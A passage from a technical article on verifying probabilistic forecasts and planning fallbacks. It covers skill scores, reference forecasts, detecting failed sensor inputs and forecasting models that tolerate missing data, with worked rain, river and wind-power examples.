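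For this reason, Aitken and colleagues argue that a service should distribute a forecast only if it beats evolving expectations. Some farmers take a published probability at face value and set aside what they already know, so a poor forecast can leave them worse off than none. Likewise, showing a flagged average as a fallback is better than showing nothing only if the average takes account of what readers can see for themselves.

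The researchers then combined evolving expectations with rainfall forecasts from NGCM and AIFS, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using weights that depend on how far ahead the forecast is. For 2000–2024, the blend's Brier score one week ahead was about 25% better than the fixed climatology's but only 15% better than that of evolving expectations. The blend outperformed evolving expectations up to four weeks ahead in that period and up to three weeks ahead in 1965–1978.

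In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts from the blend to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The monsoon reached the mainland on May 24, eight days early, then stalled from May 29 for more than two weeks. The blend's Brier score was about 20% better than that of fixed climatology, which did poorly. That comparison excludes forecasts sent after the rains had begun locally. In seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had begun before the first one arrived.

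A service that uses AI rainfall forecasts could fall back to the evolving expectations model if those forecasts stopped, though the study did not test an outage. The model needs only the historical record and whether onset has occurred. In a dry year, anyone can tell whether it has. After a recent wet spell, it may take up to 30 days to be sure, because a dry spell could still follow.

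## Measuring skill against the reference

A skill score is the share of the reference forecast's error that a forecast removes. Aitken and colleagues reported a score of about 25% for their monsoon forecasts, measured against fixed climatology. A service that plans a fallback needs to know its own model's skill score, especially for days when inputs have failed. If the score on those days is below zero, users would be better off with the reference.

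### The formula

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general form as

skill = (S − S_ref) / (S_best − S_ref).

Here S is the average score of the forecasts, S_ref is the average score of the reference on the same cases, and S_best is the score of an ideal forecast. Skill is 1 for an ideal forecast, 0 for the reference, and negative for a forecast that does worse than the reference. When skill is negative, EUMeTrain notes, "one might as well use the standard forecast instead".

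An ideal forecast has a Brier score or squared error of zero. For these measures, as Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025) note in *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement*, the formula reduces to

skill = 1 − S / S_ref.

A skill score based on the Brier score is called the *Brier skill score*. For quantities such as temperature, the usual skill score is based on the mean squared error. Hydrologists call that version the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency when the reference is the average of the observations.

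To interpret a skill score, readers need to know which error measure it uses. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) gives the example of a forecast with an error of 3 and a reference with an error of 4, for a skill of 0.25. If these are mean absolute errors, the forecast is on average 25% closer to the outcome than the reference, but if they are mean squared errors, its root-mean-square error is only 13% smaller than the reference's.

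### How an average hides a failure

The contractor's rain model can serve as an example. With healthy inputs, it gives 10% on two days in three and 70% on the third, and both figures are calibrated. Climatology publishes their average, 30%, every day and has a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is also the variance of the outcomes when rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. The variance of the model's forecasts is

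(2/3 × 0.2²) + (1/3 × 0.4²) = 0.08.

As long as the forecasts have the right average, the expected Brier score is

variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance of the two.

For calibrated forecasts, the covariance equals the variance of the forecasts. The healthy model therefore scores 0.21 + 0.08 − 0.16 = 0.13, and its skill is 1 − 0.13/0.21 = +0.38.

If the inputs fail in a way that makes the forecasts unrelated to the weather, the covariance falls to zero. The model still gives 10% on two days in three and 70% on the third, but the score rises to 0.21 + 0.08 = 0.29, and the skill falls to −0.38.

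The table adds the results for a service whose inputs fail in 5% of cases.

| Cases | Forecast published | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs healthy | Model | 0.130 | +0.38 |
| Inputs failed | Model | 0.290 | −0.38 |
| Inputs failed | Climatology | 0.210 | 0.00 |
| All, 5% failed | Model throughout | 0.138 | +0.34 |
| All, 5% failed | Model, with fallback to climatology | 0.134 | +0.36 |

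A manager who sees only the overall skill of +0.34 would conclude that the model works well, without learning that one forecast in twenty is worse than the yearly average. In this example, overall skill stays positive until the inputs fail half the time.

A year of daily forecasts would not reliably reveal the problem either. If the days are independent, the healthy model's skill over a year has a standard error of about 0.06. That is larger than the drop from 0.38 to 0.34 and three times the 0.02 that the fallback adds.

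The service therefore has to measure skill separately for each input condition, such as all feeds working, radar out, or radar and gauges both out. *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification* (Richling, Grieger and Rust, 2025) presents a way to do this for climate forecasts, because a forecasting system and its reference can both perform differently in different situations. The overall skill is a weighted average of the skill under each condition. Each condition's weight is its share of the cases, multiplied by the ratio of the reference's score under that condition to the reference's overall score. In the rain example, the reference scores 0.21 under both conditions, so the weights are the shares of cases, 95% and 5%.

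Real outages may provide too few cases. Five percent of a year is 18 days, and skill measured over 18 such days has a standard error of about 0.3. A measured skill of −0.38 would be good evidence that the model had become much worse than usual, but weak evidence that it had become worse than climatology. The service can get more cases by rerunning the model on a year of archived days with the radar feed removed, which cuts the standard error to about 0.07. The test has to imitate the real failure, so if the live program reuses old images when the feed stops, the test should too.

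### Why the skill falls

In 1988, Allan Murphy split the mean-squared-error skill score into terms that help to explain such a fall. With climatology as the reference,

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_y)² − (m_f − m_y)²/s_y².

In this formula, r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, s_f and s_y are their standard deviations, and m_f and m_y are their averages. The climpred software package includes this version of the score among its tools for checking climate forecasts.

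The first term, r², is the skill the forecasts could have if they had no bias, so Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, treat it as a measure of potential rather than actual skill. The second term penalizes *conditional bias*, which arises when forecasts vary too much or too little for the information they contain. The third penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average.

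Suppose a forecast is right on average and varies as much as the outcomes do. Many designers would want this, because the forecasts then look realistic. With s_f = s_y and m_f = m_y, the formula becomes

skill = r² − (r − 1)² = 2r − 1.

Such a forecast does worse than climatology whenever its correlation r is below 0.5, even though any positive correlation means it contains some information. Persistence is one example, so it needs an autocorrelation above 0.5 to beat the average. At r = 0.5 the skill is zero, but halving each forecast's departure from the average would raise the skill to r², or 0.25.

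The rain model's forecasts vary less than the outcomes. The ratio of their standard deviations, s_f/s_y, is √(0.08/0.21), or 0.62. With healthy inputs the correlation r is also 0.62, so there is no conditional bias and the skill is 0.62² = 0.38. When the inputs fail completely, r falls to zero but the ratio stays at 0.62. The potential skill falls to zero, and the penalty for conditional bias subtracts another 0.38.

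*Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* makes the same division, using the terms resolution and reliability. When its inputs work, the model has a resolution of 0.08, which is how much its score improves from separating wet days from dry ones. The failure removes this resolution and adds a reliability penalty of 0.08 for miscalibration. Switching to climatology removes the penalty but doesn't restore the resolution, which requires new information.

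Most failures are partial. If the rain model's forecasts keep their average and spread while r falls, its skill is 0.62 × (2r − 0.62), which reaches zero at r = 0.31, half the healthy correlation. Any model that was calibrated before the failure also reaches zero skill at half its healthy correlation, provided its forecasts keep their average and spread. If r falls to 0.4, the rain model still beats climatology, with a skill of +0.11. At r = 0.2 its skill is −0.13, but it would be +0.04 if the service shrank the forecasts toward 30% by the right amount.

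A failure can also change the average. Suppose the radar program sends the model an empty sky every night, so the model publishes 10% every day. Its Brier score is 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25, and its skill is −0.19. That is better than the −0.38 of the forecasts that still varied, because the stuck model never forecasts a high chance of rain on a dry day. A low skill score alone doesn't identify the fault, but together with the three terms it can help an engineer find it.

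### References that are too easy to beat

The choice of reference can greatly change a model's apparent skill. In the earlier temperature example with an autocorrelation of 0.6, the squared errors of climatology, persistence and damped persistence were 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 times the variance. A model with a squared error of 0.60 times the variance has a skill of 0.40 against climatology, 0.25 against persistence and only 0.06 against damped persistence. Using the blend as the standard, as Murphy argued for, therefore also lowers reported skill.

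During an outage, the relevant reference is the forecast that the service would publish in place of the model's. If the service could still publish damped persistence, a degraded model with an error of 0.80 should not stay in use just because it beats climatology.

An even weaker reference can make the failed rain model look skillful. Suppose the reference forecasts a 100% chance of rain on a random 30% of days and 0% on the others. These forecasts contain no information about which days will have rain, and their expected Brier score is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Against this reference, the failed model's score of 0.29 gives a skill of +0.31. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, suggest requiring a forecast to beat the best unskilled alternative, which for the Brier score is the base rate.

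Pooling places with different climates can also create false skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where nobody can predict the weather. Daily maximum temperatures average α on one island and −α on the other, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the event to forecast is a temperature above zero. The forecasts for each island are random draws from its own climate, so they should have no skill. But when Hamill and Juras pooled the islands and followed the usual method of using a single base rate, here 50%, as the reference, the skill score rose as the two climates moved apart. At α = 1, the event happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and a forecaster who issued those percentages every day would get a Brier skill score of about 0.46.

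Hamill and Juras found a similar effect in real forecasts of more than 5 mm of precipitation a day over the United States, for January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the equitable threat score, which measures how often the event was correctly forecast out of all the times it was forecast or happened, adjusted for hits expected by chance. The score was 0.415 when they pooled all the locations, but about 0.28 when they divided the locations into six groups by base rate and averaged the groups' scores.

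Pooling can also give some places too much weight. In another of their examples, the forecasts had no skill on one island and considerable skill on the other. When the event became much more common on the second island, that island supplied over 98% of the hits, and the combined threat score rose to 0.50, close to the second island's 0.53. A plain average of the two islands' scores would have been about 0.27.

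Pooling seasons can have the same effect. If it rains on 40% of days in November and 15% in July, a service that publishes those two averages as its forecasts has a skill of 0.08 against the pooled average of 27.5%. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring different climates separately and, before using a measure, checking that climatology scores zero on it.

Outage days may also have a different base rate, for example when storms knock out the radar. If it rains on 60% of those days, the usual 30% forecast would score 0.33 during outages, while a forecast of 60% would score 0.24. Scoring the failed model against the 30% forecast would make it look better than it is.

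### When a skill score rewards hedging

The Brier score is proper, but dividing it by the reference's score can make it improper. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

The problem is severe if a service calculates a skill score for each day and then averages them. A reference forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.09 on a dry day and 0.49 on a wet one. Each day's skill score divides the service's squared error by the reference's, so a given error counts more than five times as much on dry days. The honest forecast for a service that knows only the 30% base rate is 30%, which earns an average skill of zero. If the service published 7% every day instead, it could expect an average skill of +0.43, higher than the +0.38 that the healthy model earns under the ordinary Brier skill score.

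The ordinary skill score avoids most of this by averaging the scores before dividing. Whether it is fully proper depends on where the base rate comes from. As Jolliffe and Stephenson explain, a base rate from separate data makes the reference score a constant, and dividing by a constant doesn't change which forecast is best. If the base rate comes from the days being scored, the reference score varies with the outcomes, so the skill score is improper and becomes proper only in the limit of a very large sample.

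If the reference uses the rain frequency from the same days being scored, forecasters have an incentive, usually small, to hedge by publishing a figure other than the one they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of ten days has an independent 30% chance of rain, and must publish the same figure for all ten. If the evaluator discards periods that are all wet or all dry, the best figure to publish is about 27%. A service can remove the incentive by fixing the base rate from earlier records.

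Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, state that skill scores rank forecasts in the same order as the underlying scores and so give forecasters the right incentive. Their conclusion differs from Gneiting and Raftery's because they define skill as a ratio of long-run expected scores, in which the reference score is a fixed number. Gneiting and Raftery's warning applies to scores calculated from a limited set of forecasts.

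Some meteorologists want a score to be *equitable*, meaning that every constant forecast gets the same expected score. The Brier score is not equitable, so a forecaster with little skill may do better by issuing an unskilled forecast, according to slides on hedging from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. This is an advantage for a fallback, because a service that has lost its information should return to the base rate. Under an equitable score, where it rains on 30% of days, a constant forecast of 90% would be expected to do as well as a constant forecast of 30%.

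Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a broad class of scores cannot be both proper and equitable. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, show that some scores can be both if they don't have to change smoothly with the forecast probability. But they also found that SEEPS, an equitable score popular for testing rainfall forecasts, can favor much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates, even when the forecaster's probabilities are identical. A service that tuned its single-valued rainfall forecasts to SEEPS could therefore publish different amounts for two cities with different climates even when its rainfall probabilities for both were the same.

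### Short records

Skill scores are also biased when the record is short. Wheatcroft considers two equally accurate forecasts whose errors are independent and normally distributed. Their true skill relative to each other is zero, but the expected skill score over N cases is

1 − N/(N − 2).

This bias is −0.125 for 18 cases and −0.02 for 100. It comes from dividing by an uncertain reference score, which is sometimes very small by chance. Wheatcroft prefers to report the difference between the two scores because it doesn't have this bias. The service could report that the rain model's Brier score is 0.08 better than climatology's when its inputs work and 0.08 worse after they fail.

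Consecutive days often have similar weather, which makes a short record even less informative. Pohle and colleagues compared two economic forecasting models and found that allowing for dependence over time roughly doubled the width of the confidence intervals for skill. The estimated improvement from the more flexible model started at 15% and stayed positive at every horizon. But when they also allowed for testing many horizons at once, the improvement was statistically significant only up to the third quarter ahead.

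A service that scores each input condition separately has the same problem. Four conditions at seven lead times give 28 skill scores. If each score has its own 90% interval, about three of the intervals would miss the true value by chance. Pohle and colleagues offer wider intervals designed to cover all the true values at once.

### Why the log score needs a difference

The *log score* is a proper score based on the logarithm of the probability p that the forecast gave to what happened. Wheatcroft uses −log₂(p), which is measured in bits, and lower scores are better. In the rain example, climatology scores 0.88 bits, the healthy model 0.61 and the failed model 1.19. As a geometric average, the healthy model's 0.27-bit advantage means it gives the actual outcome about 21% more probability than climatology does, while the failed model gives it about 19% less.

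These differences are easy to interpret, but a ratio of log scores is not. The skill formula needs the best possible score, which is zero for a yes-or-no event. A continuous quantity such as temperature has no best possible score, because the score uses the probability density at the outcome, which can be arbitrarily high.

A log score of zero has no special meaning either, because the score depends on the units. Suppose two calibrated normal forecasts of temperature have standard deviations of 4 °C and 3.2 °C. Their expected log scores are 4.05 and 3.73 bits, so the sharper forecast would have a skill of 8.0% under the ratio formula. In Fahrenheit, both scores are 0.85 bits higher, and the same forecast would have a skill of 6.6%. The difference between the two scores is 0.32 bits in either unit. Pohle and colleagues therefore exclude the log score from their skill scores but allow direct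 comparisons of log scores.

### Counting the fallback cases

An evaluator also has to decide whether the fallback forecasts belong in the score at all. The "equal chances" (EC) areas on the US seasonal maps raise the same question. The Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* names the Heidke skill score as the Center's measure. For outlooks with three equally likely classes, it is

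(hits − expected hits) / (forecasts − expected hits),

where a hit means that the favored class occurred, and one third of the forecasts would be hits by chance.

Suppose a map has 200 squares. Forecasters favor a class in 80 of them and mark the other 120 EC. The favored class occurs in 40 of the 80. Leaving out the EC squares gives

(40 − 26.7) / (80 − 26.7) = 0.25.

An EC square has no favored class, so it can't be an ordinary hit or miss. An evaluator who wants to include it can count it as one third of a hit, the number expected by chance. The 120 EC squares then add 40 hits, and the score becomes

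(80 − 66.7) / (200 − 66.7) = 0.10.

With this convention, the score for the whole map equals the score without EC multiplied by coverage, the share of squares where forecasters favored a class. Here that is 0.25 × 40% = 0.10. With the shares of EC that Meyer and colleagues found in Wisconsin, a score of 0.25 without EC would fall to 0.09 for temperature and 0.04 for precipitation once EC is included.

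The same decision can also raise one score and lower the other. Suppose the forecasters replace EC in 40 more squares where their favored class has a 40% chance, and that class occurs in 16 of them. These forecasts are better than chance but less successful than the first 80. The score without EC falls from 0.25 to 0.20, while the score for the whole map rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Forecasters judged only on the score without EC would do better to leave those squares as EC, even though users would lose some information.

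The rain service has the same choice. If it excludes its fallback days, its skill is +0.38 however often the radar fails. If it includes them, its skill is +0.36 with outages on 5% of days and +0.19 with outages on half of days. Excluding them measures the model when it is working, and including them measures the forecasts users received over the year. The service should publish both figures along with its coverage. How much coverage is best is a separate question, which risk-coverage curves can help answer.

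Calculating both requires a record of which forecasts were fallbacks, since the published numbers don't always show it. The service should store the source of every forecast and the state of the predictor's inputs at the time, even if it doesn't show all of this to users.

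## Detecting failed inputs and handling partial loss

A service must detect that an input has failed before it can record the failure, and inputs often fail without causing a crash. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people who work on such systems at banks, online retailers and technology firms. In six of the seven groups, the main problem was faulty data, such as tables that had stopped updating or columns that arrived empty.

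A failed input can be absent, late, frozen at an old value, replaced by a default, or plausible but wrong, and no single check detects all five.

### Checks and their blind spots

A manual from U.S. IOOS (2020), the American ocean-observing network, describes 13 automatic tests for temperature and salinity readings. The gap test detects missing and late data by comparing the latest reading's time stamp with the current time. A four-hour-old radar image would also fail this test if the allowed gap were one hour.

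The gap test works only if the timestamp shows when the instrument took the reading. A program that copies an old image into a new file may stamp it with the current time. A participant in Leest and colleagues' study described a table that had not refreshed, which left another table that drew on it missing part of its data. A service can avoid this by carrying the original measurement time through every step. According to the manual, the test still misses some clock errors even then.

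Late data can also mislead engineers when they test the model afterwards. An image that arrives at 6:05 is too late for a six o'clock bulletin, but it will still be in the archive. Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025), in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, point out that forecasters often train and test on complete records, even though some readings would have been unavailable in real time. An archive should therefore store arrival times too.

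A frozen sensor passes the gap test because it keeps sending new messages with the same value. The manual's flat-line test marks a reading as suspect when three in a row agree to within 0.05 degrees, and as failed when five do. A sensor wrapped in debris may still vary slightly, so another test checks for too little variation over a longer period, such as less than 0.1 °C in 12 hours. *Stream DaQ* (2025) presents a tool for monitoring live data that also has separate checks for dead and frozen streams.

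Flat-line tests suit quantities that rarely stay constant. On daily rainfall, they would raise far too many false alarms, because rain gauges often read zero for days. In the invented year of rain forecasts, 71% of days were dry, so if days were independent, about 18% of five-day stretches would be completely dry.

Some programs replace missing values with a default, such as −999 or zero. A range test catches −999. For sea temperature, the manual's example range is −2.5 to 40 °C. But a range test misses a false zero in rainfall data, because zero is a valid reading, and an empty radar image looks like one from a dry night. Counting missing values works better. If a column is normally empty in 2% of records and is empty in 60% today, it has probably lost its source. The count has to run before the program fills the gaps, or it won't find any.

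A narrower range flags more faults but also more real events. The manual suggests seasonal limits, such as 12 to 18 °C in spring, but a reading outside them counts only as "suspect or of high interest", never as failed. An unusual value may come from a broken sensor or from the kind of event users most need to hear about.

Plausible but wrong values are the hardest to catch. For example, marine growth on a salinity sensor gradually lowers its readings, and operators usually notice only when they replace the sensor. According to the manual, automatic real-time checks will most likely miss such drift.

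Comparing an input with a second source can reveal an error much sooner. Suppose a thermometer starts reading 1 °C too high, daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C, and an alarm requires the average to be three standard errors from normal. Detecting the error from that thermometer alone takes (3 × 4 / 1)² = 144 independent days. If the difference between its readings and those of a nearby thermometer normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, comparing the two reveals the error in three days.

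Few sensors have such a neighbor. According to the manual, sensors in the sea can often give very different readings when they are a few hundred meters apart horizontally, or less than 10 meters apart in depth. Two sensors can also fail together, so the manual recommends choosing sensors that use different technologies and servicing them at different times.

Correct values at the wrong time are another form of this failure. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting model on German electricity prices, giving it forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output as inputs. Shifting those inputs by 16 hours roughly doubled the error, which was about as bad as leaving them out. The shifted values were all genuine, so a range or variance test would have passed them.

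A test for distribution shift compares recent inputs or forecasts with those from a normal period. Teams in six of Leest and colleagues' groups monitored their models' outputs this way, and those outputs were the main signal they watched. Such a test would soon detect a rain model stuck at 10%, but it would miss one whose forecasts keep their usual distribution after they stop following the weather.

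Shift tests also react to real changes, such as a wet month or a sales campaign. To reduce false alarms, one team acted only when several signals changed together, such as a rise in missing values and a change in the predictions. This rule misses faults that show up in only one signal. Leest and colleagues recorded what teams do but did not measure how many faults each check catches, so a service has to measure this by inserting artificial faults into its own archive. It also needs a rule for acting on an uncertain alarm.

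### Why the model's confidence is a poor alarm

Waiting for the model to become unsure can miss a fault, because the model computes its confidence from the inputs it receives. A fault that makes those inputs look normal leaves its confidence unchanged, and a fault can even raise it. The old images of a clear sky lead to a 9% chance of rain, a more confident forecast than the 45% that a working model gives when a front may stall.

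*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) describes the same danger when an input is missing. If the model stays equally confident, its operators cannot tell a prediction made with full information from one made with less.

Tests on AI models that combine text, images and sound support this concern. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), corrupting two inputs reduced average accuracy to about 61%, while average confidence stayed at 78% or more for each of the eight models whose confidence the researchers could measure. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, six of the eight stayed at or near 100% confidence at every level of corruption. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), four models rated their own confidence as low, medium or high, and corrupting text, images and sound together raised the share of wrong answers given with high confidence from 17%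 to 32%.

Confidence fell somewhat in the first of these tests when the models answered directly, so low confidence is some evidence of a fault. But an alarm based on it would also go off on hard cases with good inputs, and it would not go off on the night of the clear-sky images.

### Dropping a bad input

Once a check flags an input, the service can discard it and treat it as missing, which is usually the cautious choice. In robot vision, *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) identifies a recurring failure in which a system does worse using a corrupted sensor and a sound one together than using the sound one alone.

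The electricity example is a partial exception. When Meyer, Sole and colleagues shuffled the hours of the demand and generation forecasts, the model still did better than with no such inputs, because the values showed the general level of demand and generation. A test on archived days can show whether a model does better with faulty inputs or without them.

After dropping an input, the service may still have most of its information. It can fill the gap with an estimate, switch to a separate model that doesn't need the input, or use one model trained to handle missing inputs.

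A small example shows how the choice affects accuracy. Suppose a river's flow is the sum of the rain at two gauges, x₁ + x₂, with flow and rain both measured as departures from their averages. The rain at each gauge has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8, so the flow has a variance of 3.6. Now suppose gauge 2 fails.

- If the service fills the gap with gauge 2's average, which is zero, the forecast is x₁. The squared error is 1.00, for a skill of 0.72 against climatology.
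- If the service refits the model to gauge 1 alone, the forecast is 1.8x₁. The squared error is 0.36, for a skill of 0.90.

The refitted model gives gauge 1 more weight because heavy rain there usually means heavy rain at gauge 2 too. Replacing the missing reading with the best estimate from gauge 1, 0.8x₁, would give the same forecast, but only because this model is linear. If the river floods only above a certain rainfall, a single estimate leaves out the chance that much more rain fell at the missing gauge.

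Refitting for every possible gap is hard because n inputs that can each fail have 2ⁿ combinations of working and missing inputs. That is four combinations for two gauges and almost 17 million for 24 inputs.

### Wind power with missing readings

Stratigakos and Andrianesis used those 24 inputs, the three latest quarter-hourly readings from a 100-megawatt wind farm in New York State and seven others nearby, to forecast the first farm's output. The model also received a weather-based forecast that was always available. The industry's standard way to fill a gap is persistence.

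Their alternative changes the model's weights according to which inputs are missing. In the two-gauge example, losing gauge 2 would add 0.8 to the weight on gauge 1. Training repeatedly searches for the set of missing inputs that would cause the largest error and adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

One set of adjustments cannot suit every combination of missing inputs, so the method also divides the combinations into a few groups, each with its own weights. It starts with the input whose loss most harms the forecast. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, that was the farm's own latest reading, followed by the latest reading from a neighboring farm. The most important gaps therefore get a nearly dedicated model, while the rest share weights chosen for the worst case.

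Persistence filling was the most accurate method when gaps lasted only one reading, with the new method slightly behind. When gaps lasted longer, persistence became much less accurate and the new method did better. In the harshest test, if one reading was missing, there was a 90% chance that the reading 15 minutes later was missing too, so gaps lasted two and a half hours on average. About two thirds of the readings were missing at any time. Even with two groups, the linear version of the new method beat persistence in this test for forecasts 15 minutes ahead. Going from 20 groups to 100 reduced the error only from 7.51% to 7.43%.

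The missing readings mattered more 15 minutes ahead than four hours ahead. With ten groups, the harshest test raised the linear model's error 15 minutes ahead from 2.6% to about 8.1%. Persistence had an error of only 3.5% when its reading was available, so a user with access to a live meter would have done better with persistence. Four hours ahead, the model's error rose only from 16.7% to about 18.4%, because the weather forecast mattered more at that range. That was still below the 23.8% error of persistence with every reading intact.

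The researchers removed readings at random, regardless of the weather or the farm's output. In practice, a storm might cut communications just as the wind changes, so the losses could do more harm than they did in these tests.

### Flood forecasts and the masked mean

Google's flood forecasting model uses weather data from four providers, any of which can have an outage. It is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence of past days one at a time. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to deal w___ missing input data* that such models typically read the past 365 days, so one missing day disrupts forecasts for a year if the model can't handle gaps.

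They compared three ways to train a single model that tolerates gaps:

- *Input replacing* puts a zero in place of each missing value and adds a marker that tells the model which data are missing. Without the marker, the model could not distinguish a gap from a real zero.
- *Masked mean* passes each provider's data through its own small network, which turns them into a list of numbers of a fixed length. It then averages the lists from whichever providers are available, so the main model always receives an input of the same size.
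- *Attention* also averages the lists, but it learns how much weight to give each provider, depending on the river basin and on which data are available.

The tests covered 531 river basins and used three sets of daily weather data. In one experiment, each set was missing at random on up to 60% of days. At the 60% rate, all three were missing on about a fifth of days. With no data missing, the tolerant models were about as accurate as an ordinary model that needs all three sets. As gaps increased, the Nash-Sutcliffe scores of all three methods fell at about the same rate. The masked mean tended to have the best Kling-Gupta efficiency. The attention method mostly learned to weight the three sets equally, as the masked mean does by design.

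In another experiment, they removed one or two of the data sets entirely and compared the tolerant models with models trained only on the sets that remained. The dedicated models were usually more accurate when one set remained, but their advantage over the masked mean and attention was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The differences were even smaller when two sets remained. A service could therefore maintain one tolerant model instead of one for each combination of data sets, with little loss of accuracy.

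Google uses the masked mean in the models behind its public Flood Hub. *How to deal with missing input data*, a conference poster by Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues, stresses that training data has to include gaps, which can be made by randomly removing inputs. Microsoft researchers Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used a similar technique in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, randomly removing weather-station readings while training the part of their system that maps current conditions.

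The flood results probably show a best case for tolerating missing inputs. The three data sets describe the same weather and, as Gauch and colleagues note, are of similar quality, so each can largely replace the others. Losing the only radar would reduce accuracy more. The researchers never removed all three sets for the whole period, so the study doesn't show how the model would perform with no weather data. A service still needs a reference forecast for that case.

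### Faults that the model is not told about

Masked training prepares a model for gaps that the service has detected. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of faults on data from an air-quality station, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and freeway sensors. They simulated eight faults one at a time, including drift, noise, stretched timing, stuck sensors and missing data. For each model, they divided the squared error under each fault by the squared error on clean data and reported the highest of the eight ratios.

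The most accurate model on clean data was not always the best under faults. On the freeway data, PatchTST had the lowest clean error but the second-highest ratio, and another model had a lower worst-fault error. A service that chooses its model by clean accuracy alone could therefore pick one that performs badly when sensors fail.

Faults also increased the errors of simple forecasts. On the wind turbine data, the last-value forecast's squared error rose by 32% in its worst fault. On the freeway data, the error from repeating the previous day's values rose by only 21% in the worst case, but its error on clean data was already more than twice PatchTST's. A forecast can have a low ratio of error under faults to clean error because its clean error is high.

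No training method helped in every case. Training on related faults consistently made models more robust on the freeway data, but on the air-quality and turbine data it helped in some training runs and hurt in others. The faults were artificial, and Windmann and colleagues did not estimate how often each occurs in practice. They recommend that anyone deploying a model also test it on faults recorded in the system where it will be used.

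### Forecasting from a quarter of the history

Newer general-purpose models can forecast a series they weren't trained on, using only its recent history. Many accept a history with unfilled gaps. To measure how gaps affect accuracy, Meyer, Sole and colleagues deleted part of the history in 12 forecasting tasks and gave three such models the same gaps. The table shows each model's error as a multiple of its error with the full history. The error measure scores the whole predicted distribution.

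| History deleted | t0-alpha | Chronos-2 | TiRex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random points | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 10%, blocks | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 50%, random points | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| 50%, blocks | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 75%, random points | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.50 |
| 75%, blocks | 1.42 | 1.22 | 1.36 |

Random gaps did more harm than blocks of the same total length, which surprised the researchers. They attribute this to the models reading a series in short segments, since random gaps affect every segment. The t0 model, for example, uses segments of 32 points, so with 10% of points missing at random, only about 3% of its segments are complete. Real outages tend to come in blocks, so the figures for blocks are probably the better guide to the effect of a dead sensor.

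Part of Chronos-2's advantage came from forecasting related series together, which let it use one series to make up for gaps in another. It did less well in Windmann and colleagues' benchmark, where it had the highest worst-case ratio on the transformer and freeway data. The two tests used different data and lengths of history, and the benchmark included stuck sensors, whose readings look valid. A model that handles marked gaps well may therefore still forecast poorly when a fault goes undetected.

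The averages also combine tasks with very different results. With three quarters of the points missing at random, t0's error on a series of COVID-19 deaths was 6.5 times its normal level. A model whose error rose that much would beat a reference forecast only if its normal error were less than about 15% of the reference's.

### When the model copes with the loss

On a standard set of 97 forecasting tasks, t0's error is normally about 49% of the error of seasonal repetition. If losing three quarters of the history multiplies t0's error by 1.56, it would rise to 77%, so t0 would probably still beat a seasonal forecast made from complete data. This estimate is rough because the 1.56 comes from only 12 tasks. By the same calculation, Chronos-2's error would rise from 49% to 62% of the seasonal forecast's.

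A service that switched to seasonal repetition at the first gap in its inputs would make its forecasts worse. But if it kept using t0, the forecasts' skill would fall from 0.51 to 0.23, and a user who knew only t0's usual record would trust them too much.

At the contractor's building site, the forecast can lose much of its skill this way. Suppose the rain service has trained a tolerant model that, without radar, gives calibrated chances of rain of 20% on two-thirds of days and 50% on the rest. The model's Brier score is 0.19, better than climatology's 0.21, but its skill is only 0.10, compared with 0.38 when the radar works. The service should still publish the tolerant model's figure, since it is the best available.

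With the radar due back in an hour, the contractor still gains by waiting. Covering the site now costs 20. When the tolerant model gives 20%, the restored model will give 10% with a chance of 5/6 and 70% with a chance of 1/6. The expected cost of waiting is then

2 + (5/6 × 10) + (1/6 × 20) = 13.7,

a saving of 6.3. When the tolerant model gives 50%, the same calculation gives a saving of 1.3. The average saving is 4.7, exactly what it was when the service fell back to climatology. The tolerant model has improved the forecast, but this contractor needs the notice just as much.

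## Deciding when to switch

Some checks prove that an input has failed, as when the newest radar image is four hours old, but many only show that a failure is likely. The service then has to choose between a model that may be broken and a reference forecast known to be mediocre. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this choice since the 1950s under the name *reject option*, a rule that lets a predictor withhold a prediction when the expected loss from making it is too high.

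### Chow's rule

The classic rule comes from Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a program has to name one class, such as "rain" or "dry". A right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and withholding the answer costs d. If the most likely class has probability p_max, naming it has an expected cost of 1 − p_max. Withholding is cheaper when

1 − p_max > d, which is the same as p_max < 1 − d.

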